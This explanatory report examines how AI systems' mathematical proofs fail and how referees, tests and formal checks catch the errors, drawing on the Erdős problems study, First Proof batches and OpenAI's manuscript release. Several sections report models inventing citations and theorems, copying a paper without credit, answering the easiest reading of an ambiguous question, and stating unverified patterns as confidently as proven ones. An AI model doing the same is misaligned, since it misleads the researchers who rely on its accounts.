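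| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Valid proof, but of something Erdős did not mean to ask | 50 |
| Valid answer to the intended question | 13 |
| Ambiguous, for example because the question is open-ended | 12 |
| Total | 212 |

Of the 200 answers with a clear verdict, 68.5% were wrong and 31.5% were technically correct. Only 6.5% of the 200 answered the intended question, so nearly four in five of the technically correct answers did not.

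Most of the 13 good answers were not new. Two were, as far as the team could tell, the first complete solutions to their problems, and two were partial solutions. In four cases Aletheia found its own proof of a result already in the literature, and in the other five it located a published or otherwise known solution. One of those five came with invented publication details for a paper that is still unpublished. The team had at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as the team and outside experts found earlier work. Jiang and colleagues warn that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because it includes answers found by searching the literature and because the database may list a problem as "open" without anyone having confirmed that it is.

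Most of the misreadings came from notation. The database explains its conventions, but nobody had given them to Aletheia. For example, mathematicians use "convolution" for two ways of combining functions f and g. Additive convolution at n adds up f(a)g(b) over all pairs with a + b = n, while Dirichlet convolution uses the pairs with ab = n. A valid proof about one can therefore be irrelevant to a question about the other. If f and g always equal 1 and a and b are positive whole numbers, the first gives 5 at n = 6 and the second gives 4.

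In other cases the problem statement itself was wrong. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75, about infinite graphs, as the database stated it, and the database had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. Experts then realised that Erdős had misstated the question in that paper, although he had stated it correctly elsewhere.

Unlike in Williams's question, where the models broke an explicit condition, the condition in these cases was often missing or ambiguous. Feng and colleagues still attribute some of the problem to the model in their broader paper on Aletheia. They found that it tends to interpret an ambiguous question in whatever way makes it easiest to answer, even if an expert would see that nobody meant it that way. Selection may explain part of this pattern, because easier interpretations are more likely to lead to a proof that passes the checker. They would therefore be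 over-represented among the 212 answers even if the model chose its interpretations at random.

### Errors in human proofs

People make some of the same errors. Erdős left problem 75 misstated in print. The Decoder describes a cryptography preprint that claimed an important breakthrough, but its construction did not match its theoretical definition. Human reviewers missed the mismatch at first. Google's Gemini Deep Think found it, independent experts confirmed it, and the authors updated the paper. As in Abouzaid's example, two parts of the argument did not fit together.

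*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) is a mathematician's account of their own failed proof. They submitted a long paper to a number theory journal, and the reviewer advised them to formalise the argument in Lean if they truly believed it. They did so with the help of AI coding agents, which exposed a gap. The account also discusses a refereed, published proof that mathematicians did not accept. Even short proofs by experts can need corrections. A referee read every human solution in First Proof's second batch before the test, and some were revised by their authors.

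None of these human cases involves an invented source. Feng and colleagues also say that, in their experience, people very rarely publish a result that is already in the literature, but that this has happened repeatedly with AI solutions to Erdős problems. They think this is partly because many of these solutions are so simple that they would attract no attention if a person had found them.

Aletheia's developers say it was still more prone to error than human experts. But the human examples are single cases, so they do not give an error rate for published mathematics to compare with the 68.5% in the Erdős study. The comparison would also be unfair, because the 68.5% comes from a model's attempts at open problems, while a published paper has usually gone through months of revision and refereeing.

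### What had changed by late 2026

Citations of invented papers were already becoming rarer at the start of the year. Feng and colleagues found that extensive training in using search tools greatly reduced citations with made-up titles or authors, though internet access alone was not enough. A model without search cited a nonexistent paper to support a claim about knots. The errors that remained after training were subtler. A model trained to search cited a real 1976 paper by János Galambos for a result about prime factors that the paper does not contain.

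Citations were still a weakness in October, when First Proof tested a third batch of ten problems. First Proof (2026) reports that the best models cited the literature substantially better than before, but referees judged the citations adequate in only 4 of 10 solutions by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 7 of 10 by ProofCouncil, a harness that uses the same model. A proof can be correct despite inadequate citations. In the second batch, one solution adapted a paper by Richard Schwartz partly line by line, including its labels, without citing it. The referees objected to the missing credit but accepted the mathematics.

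Wrong proofs have also become less common in the best systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of the 10 problems in October and ProofCouncil solved 9. Each team solved two more than it had in June, although the problems were different. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, but these scores do not distinguish between unproved claims, substituted problems and gaps between local steps, so they do not show which of these errors has declined most.

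Some systems now avoid errors by not answering. The third batch of problems introduced negative scores to discourage wrong answers. Siege, an Anthropic tool that runs on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted nothing for five problems and solved three of the other five, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). By contrast, Humanize, a harness built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, made major errors in every solution it submitted.

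Even the strongest unreleased models make mistakes. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones four days after OpenAI's large release in October. They consider repairs normal in frontier mathematics. Four days is very little time to read hundreds of papers, so the true number of errors is probably higher. In its announcement, OpenAI committed to better citations and exposition in future releases.

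The evidence of improvement is weakest for misread questions. A stronger model can fill more gaps in a proof, but it cannot always identify a condition that somebody left out of the question. Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification does not solve this either. More precise questions probably help. Aletheia gave twelve answers to First Proof's first batch over two runs, with newer base models than in the Erdős study. Experts accepted nine, and only one of the three failures was a misreading. The people who wrote those questions already knew the answers and had tested whether AI systems could restate the questions correctly.

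## What expert readers catch and what they miss

Expert readers found most of the errors described in the previous section. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, journals have depended for a little over a century on such readers, called referees, to advise editors whether to publish submitted papers. AI systems now produce proofs faster than referees can read them, so it matters how referees read and how often they agree.

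### How a referee reads a proof

A referee usually starts by asking whether the result could be true. A question that Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov set for First Proof's second batch shows how much a referee can learn before reading the proof. Several biased coins each give 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and they have nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For which values of p is the weighted total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights?

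Suppose there are two coins with weight 1/2 each, and p lies between 1/2 and 1. The total reaches p only if both coins give 1, which has probability p², and p² is less than p. Now suppose there are three equal coins and p lies between 1/3 and 1/2. At least two of them must give 1, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. This is also too small, because

p − (3p² − 2p³) = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) > 0.

A referee who has done these two calculations can reject any answer that includes p = 0.4 or p = 0.7 without reading its proof. Momus, a harness from Princeton, produced an answer that instead left out values that work. It included only 0 and the fractions 1/k, but Milojević and Sudakov had proved that every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ works.

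Scaling gives another quick test. Larry Guth's problem compares the side lengths of two four-dimensional boxes. If we multiply every length by c, both sides of a correct inequality between these lengths should grow by the same power of c. One referee pointed out in a single sentence that, in two of the inequalities in Momus's answer, the left sides grew like c⁴ and the right sides like c⁵, so no fixed constant could make them true at every scale.

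If the result is plausible, the referee looks for the step where the difficulty must lie. Before the test, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang described where the difficulty lay in their own problem. A solver had to see that the answer is yes, construct a certain map, and verify that the map is well defined. They gave a strong AI system a 60–70% chance of completing the first two steps and a 40–50% chance of verifying the map clearly. None of the four systems received a passing grade.

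The referee then checks the crucial step closely and reads the routine parts faster. This suits AI-written proofs, because their errors cluster in the hard steps. It works less well if the error is in a calculation that nobody expects to be difficult.

A referee can also be right to doubt a proof without knowing where it fails. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* calls the referee's report the most useful thing anyone has written about the author's mathematics, but the formalisation in Lean showed exactly where the proof failed.

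### Experiments on proof reading

For *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, Keith Weber (2008) observed eight mathematicians checking proofs and interviewed them afterwards. To check a step, they sometimes proved it rigorously and sometimes relied on an informal argument or tried examples. They also read a proof differently depending on whether a student or a mathematician had written it. This habit may mislead readers of AI-written proofs, which can have the vocabulary and layout of an expert's paper but be less reliable.

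In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests they were working out the unstated reason why one line follows from the last. They still disagreed about whether some short proofs were valid. Inglis and Alcock found little sign that the mathematicians skimmed a proof before reading it closely. Weber and Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos disputed this in a reply, because mathematicians often say they skim. Skimming is probably more useful in a forty-page paper than in a proof of a few lines.

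The four researchers then ran a larger study together, *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos, Weber and Alcock, 2013). They showed 109 research mathematicians an argument that the integral of 1/x is ln x. The argument starts from a formula that holds for every k except −1:

∫ xᵏ dx = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) + c.

As k approaches −1, the right side approaches ln x + c, and xᵏ approaches 1/x. The argument's conclusion, ∫ (1/x) dx = ln x + c, is true, but the argument relies on the unstated assumption that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit. That assumption holds here but can fail for other functions.

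About a quarter of the mathematicians accepted the argument and the rest rejected it, so two readers chosen at random would disagree about three times in eight. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians. Most of those who had accepted it did not change their minds when the researchers showed them an objection that others had raised, so they had a different standard for how much a proof may leave out and had not simply overlooked a flaw.

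### Thirty referees and 39 AI-written solutions

Referees judged much harder material in First Proof's second batch. Nature described the batch as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. Each of the ten problems had three specialist referees, whom its authors had helped to choose. The thirty referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June 2026 and read solutions of up to 12 pages. The editors replaced the AI systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger. Two or three referees reported on each of the 39 solutions, so each referee wrote roughly three reports.

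Two readers with different standards can give different verdicts on the same gap, as the calculus study showed. The organisers therefore gave the referees a practical test for errors. A solution needed only minor revisions if the referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix the error and that nobody would need to review the correction. Otherwise it needed major revisions, or rejection if its strategy was not clearly salvageable. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below minor revisions, however poor its writing or citations.

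The editors combined the reports into one verdict per solution. Abouzaid and colleagues list these verdicts problem by problem, and they add up as follows:

| Verdict | ProofCouncil | UCLA Moonshot | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Minor revisions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Major revisions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Reject | 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
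| Total | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 39 |

The first two verdicts counted as passes. Seventeen solutions passed, covering 7 of the 10 problems. ProofCouncil produced passing solutions to six problems. Errors in OpenAI's service kept it from answering a seventh, which the editors thought it would plausibly have solved. This explains why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credited the best model with six or seven correct answers. Technical faults also corrupted Momus's run, so its results may understate what it could do.

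An answer could pass without being complete. ProofCouncil received a pass on the coin problem for ruling out most values above 1/3 and proving the inequality for p = 1/k and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The referees considered part of this new. But the answer leaves most values below 1/3 undecided, as does the solution by Milojević and Sudakov. They suspect that a full answer would be about as hard as a conjecture open for almost forty years.

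### Where the referees disagreed

The editors' summaries show what each referee recommended for 24 of the 39 solutions. The referees agreed on 22 and split on two. One referee rated ProofCouncil's answer to a question about computability essentially flawless, and the other asked for minor revisions. The referees debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's answer to Payne and Wang's problem or ask for major revisions. In both cases they agreed on whether the solution should pass.

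Agreement was much closer than in the calculus study, but the conditions were easier. The referees were specialists in the exact field, had a written rule for grading gaps, and could ask each other mathematical questions. Their reports also compare the AI systems' arguments with the human solutions, so at least some of them knew a correct proof. Someone refereeing a proof of an open problem has no known proof to compare it with. The summaries for the other 15 solutions describe the referees' views but not each recommendation, so the referees may have disagreed on more of them. Harvard FAS has published a chart of the individual grades.

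Referees who agreed on a verdict often noticed different things. On the computability answer, the more generous referee found a passage describing the overall strategy "at best misleading". The passage played no part in the proof, so it did not affect the grade. The stricter referee complained that some statements were hard to understand.

The reports on a problem about von Neumann algebras, which are algebras of infinite matrices, also complement each other. One referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair ProofCouncil's proof. Another found several unjustified computations and a definition with a missing ingredient. Momus's answer to the same problem relied on an invented definition. One referee explained that the paper cited for this definition was older than the general concept being defined, while another wrote only that the proof was wrong.

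Referees sometimes doubt a correct step. A reviewer of the UCLA harness's proof about Möbius bands found one step unclear, but further analysis showed that it follows immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. A less patient reader could wrongly reject a proof over a doubt like this.

We can't measure false acceptance in the second batch, because the referees' own verdicts are the only record of which solutions are correct. If those verdicts are right, 22 of the 39 solutions, or about 56%, were bad enough to fail. If a similar panel passed one in twenty of such solutions and rejected no good ones, about 6% of the solutions it passed would be wrong, by the formula in the first section.

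### Negative scores in the third batch

Referees also waste time on proofs that an AI system had little reason to submit. At least five of the 19 rejected solutions in the second batch were marked as incomplete, which helped, but others had no such warning. In one solution, Momus first called its answer partial and then wrote most of it as if it were complete.

In October 2026 First Proof's third batch gave the systems a reason to be more careful, because a wrong proof could score below zero. Suppose a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and no answer earns 0. A system that thinks it has a probability q of being right expects to score

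q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1,

so it should submit only if q is more than one half. If wrong answers cost nothing, it should always submit.

Siege, the Anthropic tool, declined five of the ten problems and solved three of the five it attempted. Its referees therefore had half as many proofs to read, but two of those five were still wrong. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten, so it must have solved at least four of the five that Siege declined. The fact that one system declines a problem is therefore weak evidence that the problem is too hard for AI.

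### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts on 6 October without waiting for journals to referee them. In release notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), it said that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts less than a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. One of the three, dated 18 September, was about Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds.

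An abelian eightfold is an eight-dimensional complex shape that is defined by polynomial equations and whose points can be added together. Such shapes have certain invariants called Hodge classes. The Hodge conjecture predicts that every Hodge class is algebraic, meaning that it is a combination, with rational coefficients, of classes that come from smaller shapes inside, also defined by polynomials. This is especially hard to prove for Hodge classes known as Weil classes.

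A short calculation shows why signs matter so much here, though it is not a reconstruction of the withdrawn argument. Suppose the eightfold has a symmetry that behaves like the square root of −d, where d is a positive whole number. The eightfold has eight independent holomorphic forms, which are building blocks for its invariants. We can choose them so that the symmetry multiplies a of them by +√−d and the other b by −√−d, with a + b = 8. Complex conjugation turns each of those b forms into an antiholomorphic form that the symmetry multiplies by +√−d. This gives eight forms with the plus sign, a of them holomorphic and b antiholomorphic, and their product has type (a, b).

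The two numbers in a Hodge class's type (a, b) must be equal, so the construction works only if a = b = 4. If we get one of the eight signs wrong, the type comes out as (5, 3) or (3, 5), so the product is not a Hodge class and the conjecture does not apply to it. A reader who had accepted the wrong sign could still find every later step reasonable.

Papers that share a construction also share its errors. The release includes a proof of the Hodge conjecture for abelian varieties with complex multiplication, a class with especially many symmetries. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, notes that this proof does not cite the withdrawn eightfolds paper. That makes a shared error less likely but does not rule it out, because two papers can use the same faulty idea without citing each other. The proof has no Lean version, so confidence in it depends on people and AI systems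 reading the prose. The survey also warns that one technique it extracted from the release needs consistent sign conventions.

The three withdrawn manuscripts and the 14 repaired in the first four days make up about 2.4% of the release, which is a minimum.

Many of the papers depend on human readers. About 45% of papers have Lean code according to Xena's blog post, while other accounts give 42%. The figures may differ because one counts papers and the other counts the families of related results into which OpenAI grouped them. *OpenAI Math Collection* marks a whole family as formalised if the release contains Lean code for it, and its families average almost two papers each, so the share of families can differ from the share of papers.

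If the 45% figure is right, about 400 papers have no Lean code. Giving each one the kind of review First Proof organised would take about 300 specialists two days, even if no paper were longer than 12 pages. Writing proofs is much cheaper. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its ten solutions for the second batch for $117, and nine of them took under six hours in total. Reviewing the ten required at least twenty referee reports.

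### The Yang–Mills committee

A single important result can get much more attention. On 26 October OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of several for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

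A committee of five outside experts examined the proof and accepted it in November, at most five weeks after the release. Software had already checked the proof, so the experts were most useful for judging whether its definitions describe the theory physicists mean.

In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), the committee (Douglas, Gross and colleagues) also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests, a kind of fault that Lean cannot detect.

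### Which errors readers catch

Specialists are good at catching faulty citations. First Proof's referees flagged problems with references or credit in more than half of the 39 solutions. All three referees noticed that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had invented a theorem and attributed it to Guth. One reviewer for the Möbius band problem was evidently Richard Schwartz, whose paper the solutions followed without credit. Since the UCLA harness had cited other papers, he wrote, "it is pretty shocking that mine is not." Few papers get a referee who knows the missing source that well. A non-specialist could confirm that a cited paper exists but might not notice that its theorem is slightly weaker than the proof needs.

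Readers also catch many cases where an AI system solves a different problem from the one posed. The UCLA harness answered Guth's question with a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts, and the referees rejected it because they had the exact question to compare it with. If the question is misstated, as in the Erdős problem about infinite graphs, a careful referee can confirm that the proof matches the statement without noticing that the statement differs from the intended question.

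Unproved claims are harder to catch than false ones. The referees constructed an explicit counterexample to a lemma that the UCLA harness had used for the coin problem. In ProofCouncil's answer to Payne and Wang, however, the missing fact was probably true, and the referees spent a long time on it and came up with ideas for a proof before they concluded that the gap was serious. A referee in a hurry who also believed the fact might have let it pass. The calculus study also suggests that many readers who accept an unstated step do not consider the omission an error even after somebody points it out.

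Readers are most likely to miss errors that are spread across a proof or hidden in routine work. To see that two correct steps do not fit together, a referee has to keep both in mind, and the writing can make this difficult. One referee found the UCLA harness's proof about lattices essentially flawless but warned that its technical arguments were so interleaved that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line." A wrong sign is hard to notice without redoing the calculation. Careful internal reading does not remove such errors. Liu reports that in each of eleven earlier preprints, an AI checker found a mistake that OpenAI's own reviewers had missed.

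## Testing results without following the proof

A reader who cannot follow a proof can still test what it claims. For example, two short calculations can rule out some answers to First Proof's coin problem. Such tests matter most to people who use AI systems to write proofs they could not write or referee themselves.

### Results that carry their own test

A few results are so explicit that anyone can test them completely. One is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's Claude Fable and announced on 20 July 2026.

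The conjecture concerns maps whose coordinates are all polynomials. If a map has three variables and three coordinates, its Jacobian matrix contains nine partial derivatives. Wherever the determinant is not zero, the map has an inverse nearby. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has an inverse everywhere, and that inverse is also polynomial.

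Alpöge's map sends (x, y, z) to (A, B, C). If we write p for xy and u for 1 + p, then

A = u³z + y²u(4 + 3p)

B = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3p)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

A map that sends two points to the same place cannot have an inverse. This map sends three points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, for example, p = −3/2 and u = −1/2, so A = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

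It remains to show that the determinant is constant. These are the nine derivatives:

| | by x | by y | by z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3yu²z + y³(7 + 6p) | 3xu²z + y(8 + 21p + 12p²) | u³ |
| B | 3u(1 + 3p)z + y²(12 + 18p) | 6x²uz + 1 + 24p + 27p² | 3xu² |
| C | −3x²z + 2 − 6p | −3x² | −x³ |

The determinant is a sum of six products, each with one entry from every row and column, and half of them have a minus sign. Only the first two columns contain z, so we can sort the result into terms with z², terms with z and terms without z.

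- In the z² terms, the products that use the bottom-left entry give −9x⁴u⁴ and those that use the bottom-right entry give 9x⁴u⁴, so they cancel.
- Terms that take z from the first column add up to −6x²uz, and terms that take it from the second add up to 6x²uz.
- Without z, the products that use the bottom-right entry give 89p³ + 222p⁴ + 189p⁵ + 54p⁶. The other products give the same four terms with minus signs, and −2.

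The determinant is therefore −2 everywhere. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, calls this a "tedious but simple calculus exercise". Finding the map was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao points out that the determinant of such a map could have degree 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has up to 1,329 non-constant coefficients, and all of them have to vanish. Tao also explains why the map sends three points to the same place. The map is a disguised way of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, and a typical cubic splits into such a pair in three ways. Nobody needed this explanation to confirm the counterexample. By the day after the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian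 Conjecture*, had checked the derivatives, the determinant and the three points in the proof assistant Isabelle.

A Hadamard matrix can also be tested directly. It is a square array of the numbers 1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Liu reports that in August 2026 Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, announced one with 668 rows, the smallest size for which nobody had found an example. A short program can confirm it by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

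Most results have no comparable test. Later that month Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript on whether the six-dimensional sphere admits a complex structure. An internal version of Claude had produced it under his direction. Readers can't check its answer by substituting a few numbers. Liu wrote in November that experts considered the construction plausible and were still examining it, although someone had formalised the proof in Lean.

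### Testing against known answers

Between June and August 2026, Jaideep Sai Padhi worked on challenge problems set by the combinatorialist Doron Zeilberger and his collaborators. Padhi's mathematical background was one university course in multivariable calculus. Claude produced the ideas, the proofs and all the code. Padhi chose the problems, ran the programs, decided when to give up on an approach and insisted on tests. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) reports five solutions and partial progress on two more problems.

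Claude's wrong answers looked as fluent and plausible as its right ones. Padhi therefore required a known-answer test before building on any claim, which meant trying the method on a case with an independently established answer. The clearest example comes from one of the two unsolved problems, which is to count the orderings of the numbers 1 to n in which no number is exactly 2 larger than the number two places before it. For n = 4 there are 24 orderings, of which 6 break the rule, so the answer is 18. Other mathematicians had guessed a recurrence, a formula that gives each answer from earlier ones, and the challenge was to prove it.

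Claude split the answer for n = 2m into two parts, W(m) − X(m). The first part is easy. We expand z²(z − 1)²ᵐ⁻² and replace every power zᵏ with k!. For m = 2 this gives

z⁴ − 2z³ + z² → 24 − 12 + 2 = 14.

Since the answer for n = 4 is 18, X(2) must be 14 − 18 = −4. Odd values of n split in a similar way.

The X part was much harder, and Claude simplified it through a chain of five reductions. Each reduction agreed with the one before it, but this was weak evidence, because a mistake at the start would have carried through every later step. Padhi then ran a twenty-line script that compared the end of the chain with five known values (0, −4 and −48 for even n, and −1 and −11 for odd n). The script also checked two values that had not been used to build the chain. For n = 8, a search through all 40,320 orderings gives 20,906 and W(4) is 18,806, so X(4) should be −2,100. For n = 7, the corresponding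 value should be −301. The chain gave all seven values correctly.

A reader who knows no combinatorics can use the same kind of arithmetic to find a slip in Padhi's own appendix, which states that 18,806 − (−2,100) "is not the relevant combination". It is the relevant one, since it equals 20,906. The slip does not affect the result.

Padhi also tried each new program on a solved problem before using it on an open one. This exposed a routine in a published algebra library that failed on the library's own documented examples. Without the test, Padhi and Claude would probably have blamed the mathematics for the routine's errors.

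A sign error in Claude's code did more damage, because it corrupted two days of output. The results were only slightly wrong, and Padhi and Claude found the cause when they noticed that the results differed from the known answer by exactly twice a known term. If a program subtracts B where it should add B, its answer is off by 2B, so the size of the discrepancy pointed to the sign of that term.

### Controls and second derivations

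A method can pass a test for the wrong reason. For another problem, Claude derived a counting formula with a separate part for positions that are exempt from the rule. At Padhi's direction, it also designed a negative control, a version of the formula without that part. As expected, the control matched the known counts when there were no exempt positions and failed whenever there were some. If it had always matched, the full formula's agreement with the known counts would have been no evidence that the extra part was right.

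A known answer can also be too imprecise to reveal an error. One of the five solved problems concerns a count that grows like C · 8ⁿ/n⁴, and earlier researchers had estimated C at about 0.521286. Padhi's first value, 0.5212860373, matched all six digits but was wrong from the eighth significant digit. It came from extrapolating the first 110 terms of the sequence with one method. A new calculation used 500 terms and added a second extrapolation method that rests on different assumptions, and the two methods agreed on 0.52128605909. Repeating the original calculation would have given the same wrong digits, so a second derivation is useful only if it does not share the first one's weaknesses.

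Padhi's other main tool was to ask what would show an approach to be wrong. While working on the recurrence, Claude repeatedly proposed a new approach that turned out to contain an earlier obstacle in different notation. When Claude could not name a result that would refute an approach, the approach was almost always a restatement of an old one. Claude kept proposing such approaches until a calculation showed that they all led to a system with about 70,000 unknowns. Their solver had needed 29 minutes for 2,478 unknowns, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so the full system would have taken about 15 months, and the recurrence remained unproved.

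### A pattern that failed at the sixth value

Zeilberger's challenges include the game of Chomp. Two players take turns choosing a square of a chocolate bar, and each choice removes that square and everything else in the rectangle that runs from it to the bar's bottom-right corner. Whoever has to take the poisoned top-left square loses. Claude and Padhi showed that the 10 × 42 bar has exactly three winning opening moves, more than anyone had found on any bar. Their program reproduced the known results for smaller bars, and a separately written program confirmed the new one.

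They also studied positions with three full rows of length b above q rows of length 1. For each b from 2 to 7, there is one q for which the player about to move loses:

| b | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing q | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| 2b − 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

The formula 2b − 3 holds for five consecutive values of b but fails at b = 7, where the player can win with q = 11 by removing the last square of the third row. A similar formula for four full rows, 3b − 5, also holds from b = 2 to b = 6 but fails at b = 7, where it gives 16 instead of 14. Padhi concludes that "five confirmations are not a pattern". Claude had reported such patterns with the same confidence as identities it had verified symbolically.

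It is consistent to trust the chain of reductions after seven values and distrust this formula after five, because the five values were the only reason to believe the formula. Any two of them are enough to fix a straight line, so only three were real tests. The chain came from a derivation whose intermediate steps Padhi and Claude had confirmed symbolically, and nobody had fitted it to the last two values. The seven values were a check for mistakes in that derivation.

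### A false lemma that nobody tested

*Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (Chang, 2026) describes a project in which a simple test came late. The Collatz conjecture says that if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number n with 3n + 1, we eventually reach 1. Edward Chang, a computer scientist, worked on the conjecture with Claude and GPT, but the project did not prove it.

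Chang and the models looked only at the odd numbers in each sequence. A run of numbers that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 is called a burst, and a run with remainder 1 is a gap. An early version of the paper contained a lemma that no gap has length 2. If it had been true, it would have removed one of the two main obstacles in their approach.

The lemma fails for the sequence that starts at 71:

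71 → 107 → 161 → 121 → 91.

The burst is 71 and 107, the gap is 161 and 121, and 91 begins a new burst. The models had correctly proved that the gap has length 1 if the burst ends at a number 4m − 1 where m leaves remainder 7 when divided by 8. This covers 27 = 4 · 7 − 1, which leads to 41 and then to 31, the start of the next burst. But they wrongly applied this result to every burst, including those that end differently. For 107 = 4 · 27 − 1, m is 27, which leaves remainder 3.

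The false lemma survived several rounds of proofreading by the models, checks by a second model and early feedback from peers. When Chang asked the models to verify it, they checked the algebra, which was correct for the case it covered. They then treated the lemma as established and built further arguments on it. The project's computer checks tested only the case in which the lemma holds. Chang later reread the whole argument and asked whether every burst has to end the way the proof assumed. A short calculation produced counterexamples.

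Enumerating gaps would have revealed the counterexamples much earlier. By Chang's count, about 19% of gaps in typical sequences have length 2, and each of these is a counterexample. If we treat gaps as independent, the chance that 20 gaps include no counterexample is 0.81²⁰, or about 1.5%. The test required no understanding of the proof, but somebody had to apply it to the whole claim.

Chang found the same kind of mistake elsewhere in the project's error log, where the models often stretched a correct result beyond the cases it covered. A proposed counterexample can also fall outside those cases. GPT once rejected a correct proposition about numbers of the form 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 because the proposition's formula failed for 47, which does not have that form.

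### What passing a test leaves open

One counterexample refutes a claim about all cases, but passing tests usually cannot prove it. If a share f of cases breaks the claim, then n independent random tests find no counterexample with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. This probability falls quickly as n grows when f is 19%. If f is one in a million, the claim is still false, but a thousand tests would almost certainly find no counterexample.

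Finite testing can prove a claim when a theorem limits how the claim can fail. The determinant of Alpöge's map is a polynomial of degree at most 18. If it equals −2 at every point of a 19 × 19 × 19 grid, it must equal −2 everywhere, so 6,859 evaluations would prove that it is constant. Nobody knows a similar limit for the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that computations have confirmed it for polynomials up to degree 100, but a counterexample of higher degree is still possible.

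Errors can also begin just outside the tested range. One of Claude's programs used a wrong limit, which made a sequence incorrect only after about the 104th term. Every check on small cases passed, and Padhi and Claude found the error only when they fitted a recurrence to the complete sequence.

Padhi reports that comparing results with a known quantity caught every error in the project's log and that inspection caught none. This is good evidence that the tests work, but the log contains only errors that somebody found. A gap in a written proof might not change any number Padhi could compute, and someone with one calculus course was unlikely to notice it by reading.

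Padhi's 500 terms closely fit the growth law C · 8ⁿ/n⁴, and a simulation of the random walks behind the proof gave an exponent of −1.4895, against a predicted −1.5. But the law describes what happens as n grows without limit, so its proof has to cover every large n. The proof adapts published work on random walks, and in three places it cites the earlier arguments instead of writing them out for the new setting. The numerical tests cannot show that those arguments hold in that setting. A specialist would have to read them, or someone would have to formalise them so that a proof assistant could check every step.

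## AI systems as checkers

AI systems can do some of this reading too. Aletheia and Rethlas already check their own proofs, and Weinhold relied almost entirely on AI checks. But such checkers can miss many errors. Most of the answers to Erdős problems that Aletheia's checker passed were wrong.

### One judge or many votes

In the simplest design, a language model receives a problem and a proposed proof and replies "reject" or "pass". *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested such judges on AI-written proofs. GPT-5.5 passed 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. It gave a correct explanation for rejecting only 55.1% of the invalid proofs, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a faulty explanation. An expert who checked one of these explanations might find no error where it pointed and wrongly overrule the rejection.

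An AI judge can also give different verdicts on the same proof. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared six models on competition proofs that people had graded. The smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate than the best ones, but up to 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof again. The wording of the prompt affected every model's accuracy.

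Voting turns this inconsistency into a score. For example, the same model judges a proof 16 times, and the score is the share of "reject" verdicts. The user sets a threshold above which a proof fails. A lower threshold catches more invalid proofs but also rejects more valid ones.

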